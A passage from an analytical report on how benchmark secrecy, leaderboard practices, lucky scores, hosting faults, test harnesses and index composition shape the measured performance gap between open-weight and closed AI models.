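| One independent evaluator, comparable runs | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
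| Mostly so, with a serious caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Largely self-reported, submitted or not comparable | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

The bottom row contains only public benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Epoch's data had almost no Chinese open-weight models, so the team added five scores by hand from public and self-reported sources. Those five scores supply every open-side crossing on that test. Some of the difference between public and private lags may therefore come from developers reporting their own results under favourable settings, whether or not they trained on the questions. This still supports the view that open models' available scores overstate their abilities, but an independent evaluator could remove that part of the problem without keeping questions secret.

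The private column has a weakness that works against the team's conclusion. For any one test,

measured gap = true gap + inflation of the closed score − inflation of the open score.

If open models trail closed ones by longer on private tests than on public tests, the reason could be that open models' public scores are inflated. It could also be that closed models' private scores are inflated, and closed developers have had access to some of the private questions.

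OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, has the statements and solutions to all but 50 of them. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on the questions. If its models did benefit from the access, they would have crossed score thresholds too early, and the measured lag would be too long. The same doubt applies to Kimi K3's poor showing against GPT-5.2 Pro, which is an OpenAI model. Comparing OpenAI's scores on the 50 held-back questions with its scores on the rest would help test this, as would measuring the lag again without OpenAI's models in the closed frontier.

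Scores on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 come from a "semi-private" set of tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, this is 120 unpublished tasks that ARC Prize has sent to companies' APIs, with "some risk of leakage", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Another 120 tasks are fully private. Developers of closed models are more exposed to the semi-private tasks, because a closed model receives the tasks on its developer's own servers, while an open-weight model usually runs on another company's. ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the difference narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have become too familiar.

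Four of the eight private benchmarks therefore have a known exposure that favours closed models, and the problem could extend to the others. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an evaluator has to send the full question with every call to a commercial model, so the provider could log it. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosts that keep no data. This protects the questions from those models' developers, but evaluators can't do the same for a model that only its developer can run. Agreements not to keep the data can reduce the risk, but outsiders have little way of checking that a company honours them.

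Closed models can also benefit from public questions. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Public scores understate the gap only to the extent that open models gain more from familiar questions than closed models do.

The top row of the table gives a cleaner comparison because its three public and three private benchmarks each had one independent evaluator. If the private lag were still about four months longer in that row, neither self-reporting nor the known exposure of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI could explain the difference. The team's estimate of 8 to 10 months may also be somewhat high for reasons unrelated to leaks, because chance high scores and faulty hosting of open models can both lengthen the measured lag.

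### Secrecy or skill

Even those six benchmarks would not rule out another explanation, because the private and public ones test different things. The three public tests in the top row consist of science questions and competition mathematics, while the private ones cover unusual machine-learning tasks, trick questions that call for common sense, and long software tasks. Open-weight models might be further behind on the private tests even if every question were public. The WeirdML team looked for such an effect by sorting its benchmarks into four categories, and found clearly the largest lag in reasoning. But all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the team could not separate the effect of subject matter from that of secrecy. It thinks secrecy is probably more important.

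Other results show that the gap depends on the skill tested. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with closed models on tests by Vals AI, a firm that keeps many of its datasets private and runs every model on a given test with the same software. At extracting answers from long credit agreements, Kimi scored 71.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 71.8%. At legal research, Kimi scored 44.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.3%. Gradient invests in open-weight labs and chose its examples to support an argument about the value of expert training data, but the contrast is large. Keeping test data private did not by itself put Kimi behind, and the lag on any set of private benchmarks will depend on which skills they test.

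A better test of the effect of secrecy would hold the skill fixed and change only the age of the questions. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition with new problems every year, comes close. The 2025 problems have had less time to enter training data than the 2024 ones. They were not harder for people, who scored about 4% better in 2025. With Artificial Analysis's testing software, scores for Chinese open-weight models fell by an average of 13.7 points from the 2024 exam to the 2025 one, or 21% of their 2024 level. Scores for Western closed models fell by 4.5 points, or 10%.

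The Western average includes GPT-4o, which fell from 15% to 6%, losing 60% of its score. This makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it was for a typical model. The median loss was 21% for the Chinese models and under 4% for the Western ones. But there were only seven Chinese entries, two of them for Kimi K2, and twelve Western ones. The difference in averages had a p-value of 0.09, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eleven if the two groups did not really differ.

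Two other sets of scores gave smaller differences.

| Who tested the models | Average fall, Chinese models | Average fall, Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 21% | 10.4% |
| GAIR, a Chinese research group | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vals AI | 11.2% | 10.8% |

The GAIR and Vals AI sets included many weak models, which makes their averages noisy. The Vals AI set also counted Meta's open-weight models as Western, and leaving them out raised the difference to about 2 percentage points, which is still small. All three rows favour the same side, but they do not establish a large effect.

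Models trained after February 2025 could also have had both exams in their training data. Only three models in the Artificial Analysis set came out before then. DeepSeek-V3 lost 34% of its score, GPT-4o 60% and OpenAI's o1 4%. These results can't support a claim about open and closed models. A problem identical to the newer exam's first question was already on Quora. If the training data included several such problems, scores fell less than they would have on an entirely new exam.

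The evidence from older models is clearer. GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new problems written to match GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic. Microsoft's Phi models, Mistral's models and some of Meta's Llama models seemed to have overfitted GSM8K, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no sign of it. Those results and the AIME comparison make it likely that some open-weight developers have gained more from public questions than the leading closed developers. They do not show that this advantage accounts for the whole four-month difference between the private and public lags, and a percentage fall on one exam cannot be converted into months.

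### What absent private scores do to an index

Epoch AI fits its index to both public benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, and private ones, such as ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. FrontierMath accounts for four of the 59 entries because Epoch counts its tiers and versions separately. The index gives each model a single rating, so it does not account for a group of models doing better on public tests than on private ones.

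Rough numbers illustrate the effect. The midpoints of the WeirdML team's ranges are lags of five months on public tests and nine on private ones. At the closed frontier's pace of 1.3 index points a month, estimated earlier, these lags equal 6.5 and 11.7 points. Suppose closed models have scores on equal numbers of both kinds of test, and all the tests count equally.

| Tests on which open-weight models have scores | Gap in the index | Lag |
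|---|---|---|
| Private only | 11.7 points | 9 months |
| Both kinds, in equal numbers | 9.1 points | 7 months |
| Public only | 6.5 points | 5 months |

In the bottom row, only closed models have taken the private tests, so only their scores determine how hard those tests appear. As in the two-test example, an open-weight model's rating then depends only on the tests it has taken. If its public scores are inflated, its rating is inflated by the full amount, and adding private scores would then lower the rating and widen the gap. Epoch's estimate of 8 points, or six months without the 5% tolerance, lies between the bottom two rows.

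Kimi K3's index score fell after new test results arrived, although the method of calculating it also changed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* first estimated the score at 158.3 by converting the model's result on the Artificial Analysis index. Once Epoch's first test results were available, including those from FrontierMath, a direct calculation gave 155.5. The drop of 2.8 points equals about two months of progress at the same pace, but it is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate.

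This bias can arise even if nobody hides a bad result. An evaluator might skip open-weight models on private tests just to save money, without knowing how they would score, and the index would still rate them from public tests alone. A statistical model that estimates separate abilities for public and private tests could correct for this if enough open-weight models had been tested on some of the private ones.

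Whether the bottom row understates the lag depends on why the rows differ. If open models' public scores are inflated, the top row is right, and an index without open models' private scores misses four months of the lag. If closed models had seen the private questions, the bottom row is right, and adding private scores for open models would make the estimate worse. If the two kinds of test measure different skills, both lags are real, and a pooled figure depends on how many tests of each kind the index contains.

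## The case that testing practice makes open models look worse

Evaluators decide how often to test a model, which of its results to keep, and whose servers and software to run it on. If those decisions favour closed models, the measured gap will be larger than the real one, even on questions that no developer has seen. The best-known complaint of this kind concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

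The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets the chance that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). It can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never paired.

### Unequal treatment on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sets of records covering about 2 million of these contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, which had submitted open-weight models. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than closed ones.

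"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers could test unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena under codenames and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic labs.

The site also showed some developers' models far more often than others. At their peak, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Closed models received 61.4% of all the data, the 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and the 41 models that the study classed as fully open-source received 8.9%. The site had officially retired 47 models but had almost stopped showing 205, including 80% of the closed models and 88% of the open-weight ones.

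Showing a model less often makes its rating less certain but does not by itself lower it. Retiring a model can distort ratings because the prompts change over time. English prompts, for example, fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and a retired model keeps a rating based on the older mix. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models and removed one halfway through, the order of the others changed. Whether this hurts open models depends on how the retired ones would have done on newer prompts. The effect on the gap is probably small, since the best open-weight model at any given time is rarely a retired one.

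Access to the prompts could matter more. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, while developers whose models ran on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20% share. Old prompts are useful for training because users repeat themselves. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much Arena data helps by training a small Cohere model three times, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons respectively, so the largest share of Arena data raised the win rate by 112%. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to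 65.9%.

This is good evidence that Arena data can raise a model's standing on Arena-style prompts without making it better in general. But the 112% comes from comparing a model trained on plenty of Arena data with one trained on none. Developers of open-weight models also get some of the data, so the figure is not an estimate of closed developers' advantage over them.

### The operators' reply and what has changed

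The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put open models' share at 40.9%, not the 8.8% they attributed to the study. The 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The study's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. The operators also said they deliberately show the best models more often, whoever made them.

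LMArena objected that the experiment on the value of Arena data used ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation is for ordinary models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment therefore does not show how much a developer would gain in real votes.

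Some of the rules have changed since then. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list has recorded retired models since 15 June 2025. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in, and reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the ratings. As recently as April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of the adjustments Arena makes.

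Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish the score of every variant tested. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any variants they don't want.

Private testing has helped Meta, whose Llama 4 was open-weight, as well as closed developers. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 variants and then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. That model was a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please human voters. In a statement reposted by the blogger Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the downloadable version as a separate entry. Anyone who had used the customised version to measure the gap would have understated it. Nearly all of Google's private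 tests were of its closed Gemini models, so they would have made the gap look wider than it was.

None of this directly affects Epoch AI's estimates, because its index requires benchmark scores between 0 and 1 and so leaves out Arena-style ratings. But picking the best of many results can inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks too.

### Why the best of many variants looks better than it is

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants. Each score equals the true level plus a random error. The highest-scoring variant has the most favorable error, so its score will probably be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average excess depends only on the number of variants.

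| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The best of 27 variants therefore scores about two standard errors above its true level. The first few variants raise the score most, and going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error.

The size of this effect in Arena points is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and put the real effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. At that standard error, the best of 27 variants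 would gain about 10 points. With 1,000 votes each, the fewest Arena now accepts, the standard error would be √3 times as large and the gain about 17 points.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, but a developer with many tries can exploit errors of this size.

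New votes dilute the excess. If the old votes stay in the pool, a variant with 3,000 votes and an excess of 10 points will still have an excess of 6 points after 2,000 new votes, and 1 point after 27,000. In its reply, LMArena said it planned to label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In the example above, more than half of the excess would remain when LMArena removed the label.

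Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and the chosen variant's higher score is accurate to the extent that the variant really is better. Willison thought the main problem was that picking one winner from dozens of hidden tries rewards developers for gaming the site, and he was disappointed that the operators' first response didn't address it.

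On an ordinary benchmark the excess is usually smaller, because all the variants answer the same questions and so tend to make similar errors. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.71 across 12 families of related models. At that level, the best score among 27 variants would be about 1.1 standard errors too high instead of 2. Yang and Chen also calculated how large a lead must be to count as significant. Depending on the correlation, the threshold for 27 related variants was the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones.

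### Lucky scores in an index and at the frontier

Epoch's index keeps each model's highest score on a benchmark across all the reasoning-effort settings and hosting companies tried. Higher effort often improves a model, and taking the best result is a reasonable way to measure what it can do. But when several settings are about equally good, the highest score is partly luck. A closed model with four such settings would gain about one standard error on average, and an open-weight model with two would gain about half of one. If the standard error were 2 points, the measured gap would be about a point too large. Adding more benchmarks would not remove this bias, because it would favor closed models on each of them.

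Epoch has two partial protections. Evaluators usually run a test like GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, so each score depends much less on luck. The rule of keeping the best result can also favour open-weight models. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, while an evaluator may try an open-weight model on several companies' servers. This gives the open-weight model extra tries and lets the evaluator discard runs spoiled by a faulty host. There seems to be no published estimate of the net effect on the gap.

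Testing more models also gives a group more chances to cross a score threshold early by luck. Suppose eight closed models and three open-weight ones all have a true score of 48% on a test, with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points. Each model has a 16% chance of scoring 50% or more. The chance that at least one model does so is 75% for the closed group and 40% for the open group. The average best score would be 50.8% for the closed group and 49.7% for the open group, even though the models are equally good. If the closed frontier gained 2 points a month on this test, that difference would look like a lag of just over two weeks.

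The WeirdML team's comparison across 17 benchmarks relies on first crossings. The team acknowledges that this could favour closed models, since benchmarks usually test more of them. This bias comes from chance and can occur even if no one has seen the questions, so it affects private benchmarks too.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again and recorded how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled this difference for sample size to estimate how much luck had raised the top score. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks.

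They also checked the correction by using half the tasks to pick the winner and the other half to score it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that 0.9 points of this was luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points, so the first model to pass a given score may often have been no better than the previous leader.

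These figures are for the top model overall. If luck raised the best closed and best open scores equally, the gap would not change. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, so the winner's curse probably overstates the gap, but by less than the full correction for the top model.

### Faults at the companies that host open models

Many companies can host the same open-weight model, but they don't all run it equally well. Willison points out that developers often release the parameters with loose instructions for a single platform and leave others to convert them to different formats. Many hosts also use quantization, which saves money by storing each parameter with fewer bits but can make the answers worse.

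Evaluators could avoid many hosting faults by using the developer's own service. But owners of private benchmarks often prefer outside hosts, which, according to Epoch AI, tend to offer stronger data security guarantees. Faulty hosting is therefore most likely to lower open-weight models' scores on private tests, and could explain some of the extra lag found there.

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's results varied by host. Some hosts refused requests or returned empty answers, and others cut answers off before the limit they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens, or pieces of text, on this test, and a few hosts allowed fewer. When Epoch sent requests to Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, the reasoning setting did not get through, so the model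 did equally well at all three reasoning levels.

For that experiment, Epoch counted an error as a wrong answer if it persisted after three retries. Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes scores, so obvious failures should rarely lower a published score. But an evaluator can easily miss reduced precision or a wrong setting.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of these subtler faults. It tested gpt-oss-120b on 19 endpoints, each a particular version of the model offered by a particular host.

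| Comparison for gpt-oss-120b | Difference |
|---|---|
| Best and worst endpoint, composite of nine tests | 4.8 points |
| Best and worst endpoint, AIME 2025 | 9.5 points |
| 13 full-precision and 6 reduced-precision endpoints, MATH-500 | 5.5 points |
| 13 full-precision and 6 reduced-precision endpoints, AIME 2025 | 9.0 points |

The paper's abstract gives 12.5 points as the largest difference, but its detailed AIME results range from 41.5% to 51.0%, a difference of 9.5 points. An evaluator who picked one of the 19 at random would expect to lose less than these figures suggest, about 2.8 points on AIME and 1.7 on MATH-500, because only 6 of the 19 had reduced precision. According to ndurner's blog post *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Artificial Analysis found that the same model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond through Amazon than through the leading host, though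 later scores were better.

Hosts rarely swap in a different model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 96 endpoints of 13 open models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound", and compared the replies with each model's usual answers. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they were advertised as, while one advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4.

Differences in how hosts run the right model are more common. In the same audit, 22 endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of the same model's other hosts. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints, but never did at three others. Parikh did not measure benchmark scores, so the audit cannot show how much these differences lower them, but a model would probably score lower on a hard test if it did not reason.

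Moonshot AI found that wrong settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores users reported for its Kimi K2 Thinking model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also describes "widespread" differences between outside hosts and Moonshot's own service. Moonshot sells that service, so it has a reason to criticise its rivals, but its findings agree with Epoch's.

Hosting problems are worst for new models, which directly affects the measured gap because new models set the open frontier. Epoch found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Careful evaluators try several hosts until they can reproduce a known score, and Epoch calls this one of the main reasons that testing open models takes so long. Private benchmarks have no developer-published score to reproduce, so evaluators have to check the host on a public test and assume that it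 works as well on the private one.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of open-weight models on the same private benchmark through both the developer's service and an outside host, so it is hard to say how much of the lag on private benchmarks comes from hosting. A 5-point loss would be enough for a model to miss one of the WeirdML team's usual thresholds, but the losses above come from public tests and mostly from one model.

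### The harness

The harness is the software, prompts and settings through which an evaluator runs a model on a benchmark. The choice of harness matters little on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on a test with 198 questions.

On tests where a model works as an agent, the harness also supplies tools, such as those for reading files and running code. Epoch reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that harnesses have an especially large effect on weaker models. This is plausible because a strong model can often work around an awkward tool that would stop a weaker one.

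The effect on the gap depends on which harness suits which model. Suppose the closed model scores 75 and the open-weight model 68, each in its best harness. If the percentages are points, a shared harness that was the worst for both would lower their scores by 11 and 15 points, to 64 and 53, widening the gap from 7 points to 11. A harness that was the best for the closed model and the worst for the open-weight model would give scores of 75 and 53, a gap of 22 points. The reverse would give 64 and 68, putting the open-weight model 4 points ahead. But this evidence covers only two models, and the figures are the largest differences found, so most harnesses would probably change the gap by less. There seem to be no published figures for how much harness choice changes the gap across a whole set of open and closed models.

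The programming interface can matter as much. Many evaluators reach every model through a standard format that OpenAI introduced, because nearly all hosts accept it. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. These are the developers' own figures and come from different tests, but an evaluator who used the standard format for every model could badly underrate MiniMax's.

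Some leaderboards run closed models in their developers' own harnesses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to its coding leaderboard in OpenAI's Codex harness. The points a closed model gains this way are a real advantage to someone choosing between finished products, but they make the gap between the underlying models look too large unless the open-weight model also runs in a harness that suits it. An evaluator who tailors a harness to each model may end up tuning it to the test. A fairer comparison would run both models in the same few harnesses and take the best result for each. Both scores would then be slightly too high, but by roughly the same amount, since each model should benefit about equally from having the same number of tries.

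## The case that no single gap exists

Even if every score were accurate and the score table were complete, the gap would still depend on which tests were included. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. In June, the firm upgraded three tests, dropped one and changed the weights. On the new version, Kimi K2.6 scored 43 and GPT-5.5 scored 55, which doubled the gap to 12 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K2.6 also went from 2 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, to 1 point behind it.

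### How the choice of tests affects the gap

Nathan Lambert thinks treating the gap as one "distance" hides which abilities open-weight models have matched. Lambert argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that the focus of benchmarks shifts every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT came out, developers competed first on chat, mathematics and simple code, then on complex coding and other work with tools. The leading closed developers are now starting on specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare. There is little evidence yet about the gap in those fields, but Lambert expects open models to struggle there.

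The tests in an index can also influence what developers train for. Much recent training consists of practice on simulated tasks, called environments. According to Lambert, a few leading American labs pay very high prices for new environments, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese labs to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index that an environment can be built to mirror.

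An average can hide a large difference between two models on a single test. For this reason, Lambert argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) for presenting the results of the Olmo models, developed by the research institute Ai2, without averaging across tests. But in the same essay he estimates that the overall gap is steady at about six months, so he still finds a single figure useful as a summary.

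Artificial Analysis changed its index again on 27 October, adding two tests and upgrading three. Kimi K3.1 Pro had trailed the best closed model by 3 points on the old version. On the new one, it scored 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best downloadable models trailed Claude by 26 points.

The published results show where most of the 12 points came from. They don't include Kimi's exact score on FrontierCode, but the best score for any open-weight model was 28%, so Kimi's was no higher than that.

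| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond, very hard questions | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, research-level physics | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
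| The other five tests together | 50% | – | – | about 1 point |

An index of the first four tests, with the same relative weights, would show a gap of about 22 points, while an index of the other five would show a gap of about 2.

All four tests with large gaps were new or upgraded. Four of the other five were already in the index, and the fifth had changed only slightly. On one of the older tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi scored 67% and beat every closed model. This fits Lambert's account that open developers catch up on tests they have had time to prepare for.

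But index publishers also choose new tests that separate the leading models, which by itself widens the gap in points. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi would both have answered those 30 correctly, they would have scored about 78% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 9 points instead of 16. The time lag could stay the same, because giving every model the same 30 extra correct answers does not change which model reached a given level first. The jump from 3 points to 12 therefore does not mean that the lag quadrupled.

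Lambert (2026) responded the next day in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, rejects the idea of one continuous trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to the era in which its scores could distinguish the leading models. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning (from o1-preview in September 2024) and agentic work (from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025).

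For each era they chose a small set of benchmarks and the leading models of the time, and ran most of the tests themselves. They set the best result of the era to 100, scaled the other results to match, and averaged the tests with equal weights. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. At the start of the reasoning era, the gap was 12.1 points.

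Open developers then took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to match the first closed model of an era halves with each new era. Three eras are not much evidence for this rule, and the last figure depends on the choice of closed model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' tests, and open developers needed six months to match it, which is 71% of 8.5 months rather than half.

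Counting from the first closed model also leaves out closed developers' later progress. Llama 3.1 405B closed the first gap in July 2024 with a score of 86, but GPT-4o scored 95.5 on the same tests.

The eras do show that open-weight models can be level on one set of tests while well behind on another. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the first era's tests, almost the same as GPT-4o, but no open-weight model matched o1-preview on the reasoning tests until the following May. A table with only the older tests would have correctly shown a near tie on those tests that December, but it would have left out the reasoning gap. The time taken to match o1-preview also depends on the measure. DeepSeek's first R1 passed several of the same benchmark thresholds after 4.3 months, but on SemiAnalysis's composite only the updated R1 caught up, after 8.5 months.

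Some comparisons drop old tests, but the May comparison by RedMonk (2026), a firm of industry analysts, kept benchmarks that nearly all models had solved, because they record how open models caught up.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, which shows how much a trend can depend on the choice of benchmark. Dborin (2026) looked first at the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where open models' lag behind closed ones had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line fitted to that lag reached zero on about 3 December. On the same index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 and 2 to 3.5 months for recent models.

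Dborin did not take this forecast very seriously and repeated the analysis on all 18 of the firm's measures. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, over the whole period. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures rose moderately.

A composite can show a shrinking lag while the average lag stays flat because the two weight the tests differently. Suppose that test b has weight w_b in the composite, closed scores on it rise by r_b points a month, and open-weight models trail by L_b months. The score gap on that test is then r_b × L_b, and the lag on the composite is

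L = Σ(w_b × r_b × L_b) / Σ(w_b × r_b).

Tests on which closed scores are rising quickly therefore count for more in the composite lag. Suppose a composite gives equal weight to two tests. Closed models gain 4 points a month on a coding test, where the lag is 1.5 months, and 1 point a month on the other test, where the lag is six months. The average of the two lags is 3.75 months, but the lag on the composite score is 2.4 months. This matches Dborin's observation that much of the models' total improvement had come in coding.

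The flat average has weaknesses too. Four of the 18 measures are composites, and several others are two versions of the same test. Old tests can also distort the average. If evaluators stop running a test on new models, the best open score stays the same, and the calculated lag grows by a month with each monthly update. Dborin does not say how the analysis treated such tests, so missing scores may explain part of the rise on the other measures.

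The forecast looked plausible for a few weeks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5. But Mozilla still found a three-point gap on 1 September, and the gap was again three points in October, just before Artificial Analysis changed the index.

On 3 December itself, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, using the Progress Index instead of the forecast's index. That lag is closer to Dborin's flat average than to zero. The forecast was also wrong on its own index, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model and had been 12 points behind when the new version came out.

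### Differences between fields

The lag also varies by field. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The best scores on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity and four months on its general index.

Some of that difference may come from the method. The general figure is six months when Epoch requires the open-weight model to score higher, so if the furniture figure uses a similar rule, the two differ by only about a month. The furniture test also covers just 60 photos of three builds, so it is weak evidence about visual reasoning in general.

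Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these use the benchmark difficulties estimated for the general index but rate each model only on its scores in one field. A model rated 155 on the general index and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model rated 160 overall would be expected to.

If the best closed model scored 163 both overall and in software engineering, and the best open-weight model scored 155 overall and 158 in software, the gap would be 8 points overall and 5 in software. Such a comparison can show where open-weight models are relatively strong, but not whether mathematics is improving faster than software in the long run, because Epoch scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. The field ratings can also be noisy, since a model needs results on only two benchmarks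 in a field to get a rating there.

The gap can vary widely even within a single field. In February, Lambert expected open models to stay close behind in coding, because so much code is public and programs are easy to check. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 supports this. But on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, the best open-weight model was 18 points behind.

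### Why a general scale can still be useful

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) objects to composite scores in general because an aggregate score is a product of both the benchmark and the system, not an estimate of what the system can do.

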